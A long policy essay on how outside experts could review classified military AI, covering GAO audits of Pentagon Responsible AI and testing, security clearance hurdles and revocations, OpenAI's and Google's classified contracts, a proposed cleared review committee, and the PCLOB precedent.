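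Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, and three did not know.

Any serious look at a targeting system will find risks, so the six who reported some are not necessarily the worrying ones. It would be more useful to know whether the other four looked hard and found none, or did not look. The four projects without matching requirements are a clearer problem, because testers base their questions on the requirements. On monitoring, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026), which may excuse the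 three who did not know. But engineers have to build logging into a system, and adding it later costs more.

GAO cautions that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, but EconoTimes reports that they thought the real total was probably higher, so the department did not have a complete list of what a reviewer might want to examine. The answers also came from officials describing their own work, so what they admitted is probably more reliable than their reassurances.

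Other findings concern the bodies meant to help these projects. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services share methods and problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. The division that runs the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest while the office reorganised. By April 2026, four years after the department wrote its plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort (45 per cent) were unfinished.

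Bot Mutiny describes a survey in which the Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where the most sensitive work takes place. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Even officials inside the programme with every clearance they need may therefore know no more about a model than its supplier allows.

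The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address its staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. Nothing compels the department to act quickly. Czyz said the tenets are a memo, not a formal department instruction.

### The shrinking test office

Operational testing has a firmer basis in law, but the office that oversees it has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by statute. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the result. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it was back up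 to 45.

The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, having stayed at or above 237 for the previous four years. Some of the programmes had ended, merged or completed their tests, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both.

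The gap is widest on the department's fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets a service skip some of the usual steps to build a prototype or field a weapon within about five years. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's list held only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programmes in February 2026. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Its officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

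If a programme is not on the list, the service that wants the weapon may still test it, but without the office's supervision. An outside reviewer of one of those 95 or so programmes would have no independent test report to start from. Most of the 110 are probably not AI programmes. GAO found a risk that faults would go undetected, but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault.

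Two of the losses are directly relevant to secret AI. The reorganisation closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies, although the office has rebuilt its cyber assessment programme to nine posts, from ten before. The office also gave up some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for officers to oversee programmes that involve classified information. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes. Congress had also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but by May 2026 the office had not done so.

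### Two new bodies

Congress created two further internal bodies in the defence act for fiscal 2026. One is a team, required by section 1533 and led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, that must write a common method for assessing the department's AI models. The method must cover performance standards, test procedures and security. It must also cover compliance with the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team must finish the method by June 2027, and the department must apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028.

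This could produce assessments in a common format that outside reviewers can compare, which is what they most lack. But the act sets no minimum performance standard, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with 40 expert operators would not qualify, even though an office chatbot would. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. The department could also assess systems below the threshold, but the act does not clearly require it to.

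Section 1535 creates the AI Futures Steering Committee to look further ahead. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its other members are mostly senior officials. The committee must study what adversaries may do with advanced AI and propose a policy for evaluating and governing it, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends eleven months later. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the department had set it up by the April deadline.

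Both bodies may improve the department's own checks. But their members work for the department, and the officer who leads the section 1533 team is also responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces.

### The case for speed, and for leaving it to insiders

The department has a serious argument for moving faster. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and accepts "the risks of imperfect alignment" as smaller than the risks of delay. Hegseth made the argument more generally in a speech about weapons buying, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait for a better targeting system must fight with a worse one, and the new system doesn't help them if it arrives after the war. The argument is in one way stronger for AI, because the department may replace a model before a year-long review of it is finished.

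GAO's work supports the complaint about slowness. Its 2026 assessment of weapons programmes found that some of the costliest were postponing milestones again. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. ExecutiveGov reports that nearly half of the 40 programmes that entered the fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. MeriTalk reports that the fast-track programmes GAO reviewed were ending without a capability the forces could field. A service that skips the early work may just discover the problem later. However, much of this record comes from hardware, and software teams can repair a fault in days, so AI programmes may do better.

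The gaps that GAO found also seem unlikely to have sped up the department's work. A council cannot delay anyone while it isn't meeting, but officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during those months they had run into problems that collaboration would have eased. Leaving seven posts empty does not speed up the delivery of a targeting model. The department's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, on the reasoning that troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. If that is right, some of these gaps are slowing the department down.

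The argument for expert insiders is separate and in some ways better. They already have clearances, they know how units use the equipment, and they can correct a fault before anyone fires the weapon. An outside committee would need months to learn what a good test officer already knows. Hegseth's order to the test office also rested on an internal review that described some functions as redundant. On this view, outside reviewers would add another layer of staff to a system that already has too many people.

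But the argument assumes that insiders have the expertise and can use their access, and GAO found both in short supply. Test officers were covering fields they did not know. When work on a support contract stopped, it disrupted their access to test data for about two months. According to the NPR account, officials on the AI projects also wanted more help from people who understood the department's guidelines. If a team has no machine learning specialist, bringing one in from outside would duplicate little of its work.

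Insiders also depend on the people whose projects they judge. Hegseth could cut the test office by three quarters with one memorandum, even though Congress had created it to be independent. In August 2025 the department moved its AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, from the deputy secretary to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, an official in the AI office, told Federal News Network for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move sent "strong signals" that applied AI was now a clear priority. The strategy made the same office responsible for its flagship AI projects. Even honest staff may find it difficult to tell their superior that one of those projects should wait.

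## Choosing and clearing individual reviewers

An outside reviewer does not have to please a superior in the department, but she cannot examine a classified system until the government clears her. In the United States, clearance usually takes most of a year, and the executive branch can end her access afterwards.

### From nomination to clearance

Americans cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A government agency or a cleared company has to nominate them for work that requires one. For jobs in the intelligence agencies, the process begins only after a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. A university researcher who wants to review a targeting system must first find an agency or cleared company willing to nominate her.

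A prospective reviewer completes Standard Form 86, which asks about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination. Finally, in a step called adjudication, officials weigh the file against government-wide guidelines and decide whether to trust her with classified information.

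The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for 85 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). DCSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department usually decides whether the people who review its AI are trustworthy.

The trade news site ClearanceJobs reports that a first Top Secret clearance for contractors' staff now takes 243 days on average: 20 to open the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. A reviewer nominated on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI agreed to supply the department's classified networks, could have expected a Top Secret clearance in late October. The department planned to have finished replacing the Anthropic models on those networks by then.

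The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives a lower figure in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. It reports that investigations for Top Secret and similar posts take 60 days, down from 157, but this leaves out adjudication and counts only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. If the figure covered the same people as the 97-day average, the slowest tenth of investigations would average about 430 days, because 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. That is only a rough guide, because the two figures cover somewhat different groups and GAO has warned that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for oversight. The slow cases probably include many people with relatives and old addresses abroad, as many AI researchers have.

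The queue is also growing. The council counted 98,000 pending investigations in January 2026 and more than 152,000 in its report for the third quarter of the fiscal year. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the US cyber defence agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September.

The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing federal vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data and many of the jobs involve no secrets. Someone who already holds a clearance can move to another post within the Defense Department in about two days. A manager who needs a reviewer soon can therefore get a defence contractor's engineer this week but would wait eight months for a professor, which favours the engineer even if nobody intends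 any bias.

### Admission, silence and review for life

Before the reviewer can enter a special access programme, an official must nominate her again, explain why the programme needs her, and get approval from whoever controls access.

A reviewer's admission can also stall without anyone refusing it, which leaves her nothing to appeal. The government now checks cleared people continuously against criminal, financial and other records, and an unexplained entry produces an alert. ClearanceJobs reports that industry representatives told officials that an open alert can stop a person's move into a special access programme, and that they have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

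A reviewer signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement before she sees any classified material. The agreements for special access programmes and the most sensitive intelligence also require her to submit later writing on related subjects to the government before she shows it to a publisher. The Supreme Court enforced a similar promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it. He lost his earnings from it, even though the government did not claim in court that it contained classified information.

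Snepp had one book to submit, whereas a machine learning researcher may publish several papers a year. Suppose a reviewer learns that a classified model fails on wet roads, and two years later her students discover the same weakness in a public model. She may have to send their paper to the department and wait, possibly past a conference deadline, while officials decide whether it reveals classified information. Some good researchers will refuse to serve as reviewers for this reason alone. The agreement preserves federal whistleblower rights, so she can take a concern to an inspector general or, through approved channels, to Congress.

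### Who fails, and who never applies

Adjudicators work from thirteen guidelines, including ones on allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. They must consider an applicant's whole life, so few problems disqualify someone automatically, but they must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

Naturalised citizens can hold any clearance, and birth abroad is not a ground for refusal. Non-citizens generally cannot hold a clearance, but an agency with a compelling need for a foreigner's expertise can grant her limited access, normally no higher than Secret, to material that the United States would be willing to share with her country. This exception is little help to a committee that wants a Chinese or Iranian citizen to review a Top Secret model, even if she is a long-term US resident.

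Citizens with foreign ties are more likely to be cleared than non-citizens, but their cases often take longer because investigators have to check those ties. Examples include parents in Shanghai, a visiting post at a foreign university or shares in a friend's overseas start-up. The intelligence agencies look for people "free from conflicting allegiances to other countries", and an adjudicator has to infer allegiance from facts like these.

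Security checks on foreign ties are reasonable because foreign intelligence services do put pressure on relatives. But the same ties can make someone a better reviewer. A person who grew up where an army is using a recognition model might notice that a wedding convoy in the training data has been labelled as a military column. If the department clears only people with simple histories, it will probably get reviewers who know its weapons well but know little about the places where it uses them.

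Someone who suspects prejudice in a clearance decision has little recourse in court. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph examinations, then fired him because his job required a clearance. Lee alleged discrimination based on race and national origin, and retaliation for protected speech. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), Judge Katsas, writing for a federal appeals court, held that judges could not hear these claims. He relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision that stopped a federal employment board from reviewing the merits of clearance decisions. *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium, explains that the appeals court had previously left open whether *Egan* also barred constitutional claims.

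### The power to take access away

Officials who want to revoke a clearance normally give written reasons and let the holder reply and appeal. Since 2025 the government has skipped these steps in several prominent cases.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Liz Cheney and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers, according to the ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). On 19 August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence revoked the clearances of 37 more people in a post on X. One of them, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years, learned of it from a friend. Hannah (2026), in *Purged by Tweet*, writes that this veteran received no warning, interview or specific allegation, and argues that the revocations were meant to frighten those still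 serving into silence.

By contrast, the Pentagon gave a conventional reason for revoking the security clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, in August 2026. It said he had disclosed classified information about Air Force One to the media, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* (2026). Kendall said he would sue, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). If the allegation is true, almost any government would have acted, but the public cannot check it without knowing which facts about the aircraft are secret.

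Zaid got his access back. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against him for his choice of clients and denied him due process. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali distinguished *Egan* by reviewing how officials had revoked the clearance, not whether Zaid deserved one. Ali noted in the ruling that several judges on his court had already blocked similar revocations against law firms (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

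The injunction restoring Mark Zaid's clearance offers other reviewers only limited protection. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government agreed to obey the order while it appealed but left open revoking the clearance again for new reasons. A more careful official could hold an individual hearing and still revoke a reviewer's clearance. Zaid also waited nine months for his injunction, and a reviewer away for that long would probably return to a different AI model.

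The government defends a much broader power. It called Ali's decision an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president's judgment on national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*. In May 2026 its lawyer told the appeals court hearing the law-firm cases that judges could not review a revocation even if the president had based it on race, or on a refusal to pay him a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026). Four lower courts had by then ruled for the firms, Bloomberg Government reported. *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, published by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, argues that the government misreads *Egan*.

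None of these people lost a clearance for criticising military AI, and most cleared experts have presumably worked through the whole period without trouble. But the cases show that an administration can remove people it dislikes and defend the decision later. A reviewer who knows this may soften a finding without anyone asking her to. Someone does need the power to immediately cut off a reviewer who is leaking secrets. The law could let the ministry suspend her but leave the final decision to officials outside the ministry, who would have to give written reasons to whoever appointed her.

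Revoking a clearance is the most visible way to limit a reviewer, and so perhaps the least likely. An official can instead decide that she has no need to know about a particular test series. She then keeps her clearance, and there may be no public record of the decision.

### Three kinds of cleared outsider

Governments already give secrets to several kinds of people outside the programme concerned. The table compares three whose positions differ sharply.

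| | US surveillance-court adviser | British special advocate | Supplier's cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | The court | A government law officer | The supplier |
| Whom they answer to | The court | The court and their profession, not the person whose interests they represent | Their employer |
| What they see | The application and other material the court considers relevant | The secret evidence in one case | The model, and as much of its use as the contract and officials allow |
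| Whom they may tell | The judges | The judge and the government's lawyers | Colleagues and officials with clearance and a need to know |
| What they can stop | Nothing directly | Nothing directly, but they can contest evidence and argue for disclosure | Whatever the supplier's filters block |

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may carry out certain surveillance, and usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 the law has required it to keep a list of at least five cleared outsiders and to appoint one as an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint someone to provide technical expertise. The executive branch decides who gets a clearance, but a judge chooses the adviser and decides when to appoint one.

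Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rarely appoint advisers. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Activities of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts for 2024*, but it has generally made only a handful of appointments a year. Most applications presumably raise nothing new. The Office must publish the number of appointments each year, the name of every adviser, and how often the court found an appointment inappropriate. Defence ministries could publish the same three facts about reviewers of AI without revealing anything about a weapon.

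British special advocates are security-vetted barristers who work in cases where the government relies on evidence too secret to show the other party, for example when it wants to deport a suspected terrorist. The advocate sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party, often in a hearing that the party is not allowed to attend. Parliament created the role in 1997 and extended it to ordinary civil cases in 2013.

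The special advocate can talk freely with the suspect until she reads the secret evidence. After that, she needs the court's permission to communicate with him about the case, and the government can object. He may still write to her, but she may only acknowledge the letter. If the evidence places him at a meeting in Leeds on a day he spent in hospital, she cannot simply ask him where he was. In 2009 the House of Lords eased the problem by ruling that ministers who severely restrict a suspect's liberty must tell him enough of the case against him to instruct his advocate.

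Secrecy can prevent a reviewer of military AI from checking what she reads with the people affected. She may read that a model labelled a building as an ammunition store, when the baker who owned it could tell her he kept flour there. She cannot ask him if the question would disclose a target. She should therefore talk to people from the area, and to uncleared engineers, before she reads the classified file. She could also press the ministry to release enough about a strike for those affected to respond.

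### OpenAI's cleared staff

A supplier's engineers know the model better than any court adviser could, and they can fix faults as well as report them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises that cleared engineers will help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". OpenAI also presents these cleared staff as a safeguard against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

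The published terms do not specify how many staff are in the loop, which logs the researchers can read, whether they learn the purpose of a request, or whether they can halt an operation. The contract wording that OpenAI quotes deals with permitted uses and does not mention the researchers. Other clauses may cover these details, but neither side has released the full contract.

OpenAI's technical powers are clearer. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company controls. This software includes classifiers, which are smaller models that check the main one and can block some requests. OpenAI says this lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

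But those terms allow "all lawful purposes". Suppose a cleared researcher notices that analysts are using the model to rank targets and that its rankings are often wrong. This is a serious fault, but if the use is lawful, it doesn't breach the terms. She can report it only to colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, which might exclude most of the people who would decide whether to end the contract.

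The clause on weapons is also narrow. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control every shot. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, which the agreement rules out. Glover (2026) reports in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that a source who spoke to The Verge disputed how much protection this gives, because much of the work of identifying and tracking a target happens in the cloud anyway.

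Glover's other critics doubt the legal limits. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo approving it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the wording allowed company leaders to be honest with employees without knowing what the Pentagon was doing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned over the deal on 7 March, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got".

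By then OpenAI had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from brokers. The department had also confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, argued that critics put too much weight on one clause. She also argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract language, and that OpenAI keeps control of the model and its safeguards.

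Mulligan has a point, since a filter acts on every request while a lawyer reads the contract once. But a filter processes only the text of a request. An analyst who asks for the traffic pattern near a compound might be planning an air strike or a food delivery, and someone has to know which. Cleared researchers would be valuable for this reason if they can see the operation, but the published terms do not establish that they can.

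Google appears to have secured less in its 2026 classified agreement. The company has no veto over how the government uses its model, and the Pentagon can ask for changes to the safety filters, according to an article on ClearanceJobs. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the site that Google would not be able to see how the department uses the model on the classified network.

Even with full access, supplier staff would depend on both sides of the contract, because the company pays them and the customer's government clears them. They have one strong reason to object, since a scandal would hurt their employer. But a company that objects can lose the business, as Anthropic did. An appeals court later sided with the Pentagon, in a September 2026 ruling covered in Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Supplier staff are well placed to find faults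 in a model, but a ministry should not count them as its independent reviewers.

### Checking a reviewer's independence

Few reviewers would have good answers to all the questions below. A bad answer to the third or fourth should worry a reader most, because it can undo good answers to the rest. A ministry could answer nearly all the questions in public without disclosing how a system works.

1. Who chose her, and could the programme's managers reject the choice?
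2. Who pays her, who paid her over the past five years, and may the supplier hire her afterwards?
3. Who can suspend or end her access? Must they give written reasons, and does someone outside the ministry make the final decision?
4. Did she get everything she asked for, including admission to each special access programme that supplied data? If not, who refused, and how long did the other requests take?
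5. Did she choose which tests and records to examine, or did the programme prepare a selection for her?
6. Could she speak to operators, uncleared specialists and people affected by the system before secrecy restricted her questions?
7. If managers ignore a serious finding, which cleared person outside their chain of command can she tell?
8. Who reviews what she wants to publish, by what deadline, and may she disclose that they removed something?
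9. Has the ministry published her name, the date of her appointment and the reason for any early departure?

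## Setting up a cleared committee of experts from several fields

Even a reviewer with good answers to all nine questions would probably know only one field well. A targeting system can fail because of its training data, its tests, its legal approval or the habits of the people who use it, and hardly anyone could recognise all of these faults.

### One strike, eight kinds of expert

Suppose a recognition model marks a covered lorry carrying irrigation pipes as a missile launcher, with a score of 0.94. An operator approves a strike eleven seconds later, and the driver dies.

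A machine learning specialist would know that a score of 0.94 does not mean a 94 per cent chance of a launcher, because models often give high scores to objects unlike anything in their training data. She would collect earlier cases with similar scores, count how many were launchers, and search the training data for lorries carrying pipes.

A test engineer would ask whether the test conditions were like those in the war. If the testers used 1,000 photographs of the same 20 launchers, they learned much less about how the system handles other launchers than they would have from photographs of 1,000 different ones. The engineer would also check that the version in use was the one that passed the tests.

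A specialist in the law of armed conflict would point out that a mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and not to strike if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. She would ask what the commander knew at the time, and whether the legal opinion assumed that targets would be checked with a second sensor.

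A former targeting officer could judge whether another drone had been available to take a second look, and how often staff made the same mistake before they had the software. The officer would also object if the committee proposed a ten-minute check on launchers that can fire and leave in five minutes.

A human factors specialist, who studies how people work with equipment, would concentrate on the eleven seconds. If the last 200 suggestions had been correct, the operator had probably stopped checking them carefully. The specialist could insert known errors into an exercise and count how many the operators caught.

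An ethicist would ask who chose the score at which the software alerts an operator. If the score is lower, the software finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers, which endangers their drivers. Engineers may have treated the choice as a technical one, although it involves weighing some people's lives against others'.

Somebody who knows the region might recognise the lorry at once, because farmers there move pipes every spring. An investigator of civilian harm would know how to find the driver's family and establish who died, which analysts watching from the air often get wrong.

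These people also need each other's facts. Suppose the region has 10,000 lorries and 10 launchers, and the model finds nine of the launchers but wrongly marks one lorry in every 1,000 as a launcher. It will mark nine launchers and ten lorries, so more than half of its marks will be wrong. The test engineer knows the error rates and the regional specialist knows roughly how many lorries there are, so neither could find the problem alone.

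### A committee of nine, as an illustration

The membership below is only an illustration. A navy's committee would need different people from an intelligence agency's.

| Seat | Suitable background | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Retired judge or auditor, used to officials who withhold papers | Full |
| Machine learning | Researcher who trains and evaluates models | Full |
| Testing | Test engineer or statistician, perhaps from aviation or medical devices | Full |
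| AI security | Researcher who finds ways to fool models | Half |
| Law | Specialist in the law of armed conflict | Half |
| Operations | Officer with targeting experience, retired for at least three years | Half |
| Human factors | Psychologist who has studied cockpits or control rooms | Half |
| Ethics | Philosopher who has served on a hospital or military ethics board | Half |
| Civilian harm | Investigator of air strikes, helped by regional specialists who change with the system | Half |

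Members would serve one six-year term, with three seats changing every two years. They could not seek reappointment, so they would have no reason to please the people who decide on reappointments. A member whose term had ended would stay for up to a year until a successor arrived. A quorum would be five members, including at least one expert in machine learning, testing or AI security, because a group without one would have to take the supplier's word on technical questions.

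Staff would do most of the committee's work. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, had 25 staff at the end of 2023 and identified only one as a technologist, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. A committee on military AI might have 24 staff: twelve engineers and data scientists, four investigators, four lawyers, and four people to handle security, records and public reports. PCLOB's budget in 2023 was $12.3 million, so the committee would probably cost at least that much, plus the cost of secure computers.

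To prevent conflicts of interest, the committee would bar anyone who had been paid by a military AI supplier, or held shares in one, in the previous three years. Members could not work for such a supplier for two years after leaving, and could not review any system they had helped to build or approve. These rules would exclude many of the people who know the models best. They would have excluded Eric Schmidt, the first chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, who also sat on the board of Google's parent company while Google was working on Project Maven. The committee could still question such people as witnesses.

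### What existing bodies can see

| Body | Members | Access | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON (US) | Several dozen scientists, who choose new members themselves | Classified material for studies that agencies commission | Classified and public studies | The Pentagon dropped its contract in 2019, and the nuclear weapons agency stepped in |
| Defense Science Board (US) | Scientists, engineers and former officials | Classified material | Studies for the defence secretary, some public | Merged in January 2026 |
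| Defense Innovation Board (US) | Mostly technology executives and academics | Department briefings | Public recommendations, including AI ethics principles | Merged in January 2026 |
| AI ethics panel (UK Ministry of Defence) | Outside experts and officials | Policy material | Advice to the ministry | Informal, so it meets only if the ministry convenes it |
| Technology Advisory Panel (UK) | Technical experts whom the Investigatory Powers Commissioner appoints | Legal right to information about surveillance | Advice to the commissioner and ministers | Required by a 2016 statute |
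| Defence ethics committee (France) | Eighteen civilians and officers whom the minister appoints | Ministry briefings | Opinions, several of them public | Created by the minister in 2020 |
| PCLOB (US) | Five members from both parties | Legal right to classified counterterrorism material | Public and classified reports | One member left |

None of these bodies combines expertise from a wide range of fields with a right to inspect weapons. The two ethics bodies consider general policy. In 2021 the French committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. This advice covered categories of weapon and did not address whether a given model works as its maker claims. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British ministry to let its ethics panel examine how the ministry applied its principles in practice. JASON and the Technology Advisory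 Panel have better technical access, but both consist mainly of scientists, and the latter deals with surveillance.

Advisory boards that a minister creates are also easy to remove. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, dismissed the members of the Defense Science and Defense Innovation Boards in 2021 while he reviewed the department's committees. In January 2026 his successor, Pete Hegseth, merged the two into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which the War Department (2026) described as "built on speed and clarity". The board's job is to assess new technology and help the armed forces apply it quickly, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026). It planned a closed three-day meeting in May (Department of Defense, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026). Closed meetings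 are normal for a board that discusses secrets. However, this board's job does not appear to include checking whether a targeting system should be in use at all.

Officials can also drop advice they once accepted. The department adopted the Defense Innovation Board's AI ethics principles in 2020, but its January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them, as Defense One (2026) reported.

### How a cleared board examined the telephone-records programme

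PCLOB is the most useful precedent because its members could read classified files and have published a good deal about what they found. Congress gave the board its present form in 2007. The president nominates five members for six-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. All five seats then stayed empty until August 2012. David Medine, the first chairman of the new board and its only full-time member, took office on 29 May 2013. A week later *The Guardian* published the first of the documents Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA).

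The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records covered who called whom and when, but not what they said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had been renewing its approval of the collection about every ninety days. Thirteen senators asked PCLOB to investigate and to publish an unclassified report.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the board reviewed the program. Officials from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave the board classified briefings, and the NSA demonstrated the system. The board obtained secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. It also met with telephone and technology companies, academics and campaigners. In July 2013 it held a public workshop with separate panels on law, technology and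 policy, and that November it held a public hearing to identify unintended effects of the reforms it was considering.

PCLOB let officials correct its facts without giving them control of its conclusions. It sent the intelligence agencies draft passages on the programme's effectiveness but withheld its recommendations. Officials then checked the report for secrets, and PCLOB said none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. The White House received nearly final conclusions on 3 January 2014, and the board published its report on 23 January, about seven months after the senators' request.

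Officials had publicly credited the NSA's surveillance with helping against more than fifty plots. PCLOB reviewed individual investigations that had used the telephone records and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records had "made a concrete difference in the outcome", according to the report as quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program*. The board also concluded that the programme "lacks a viable legal foundation", as Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014) reported, and recommended ending it. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented in statements that Free Government Information lists beside the report. They thought the majority's test of usefulness was too narrow, since records can help investigators even when they only rule out a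 threat.

Reviewers of military AI could borrow this method by sampling the strikes that officials credit to a targeting system. For each strike, they could ask whether staff had already listed the target or would have found it in time without the software. Brand and Cook's objection would apply here too, because software that saves analysts hours of searching is useful even if they would have found every target eventually.

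The report had some influence. David Medine presented it to a House committee on 4 February 2014 (Medine, *Statement of David Medine*, 2014), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a second hearing eight days later (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2014). In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with telephone companies, but the agency could search them with a court's approval. The same law created the court advisers described in the previous section, and PCLOB had proposed something similar.

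It is hard to say how much of this the board caused. Members of Congress (2025), in a brief supporting two board members whom the president later removed, called the report instrumental. But Snowden had already made the programme notorious, an appeals court had ruled it unlawful, and the law behind it was about to expire. Obama had also announced his own changes six days before the report appeared, although he had seen its conclusions by then. PCLOB probably contributed most on whether the programme was useful, because outsiders could argue about the law but could not read the case files.

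PCLOB, however, investigated the NSA's telephone records programme only after a leak had made it widely known. The board had had a quorum since August 2012, but its four part-time members had made the law behind a different NSA programme a priority. A committee with every clearance can still overlook a programme, so agencies should have to give it a full list of their systems.

### How the board lost its quorum

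Travis LeBlanc, one of PCLOB's Democratic members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs three members to conduct business. In January 2025 President Trump removed LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, left at about the same time, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

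A district judge ruled in May that the two removals were unlawful. On 1 July, three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They noted that the 2007 statute does not expressly restrict the president's power to remove members. Courts had occasionally assumed such a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the board only analyses and advises.

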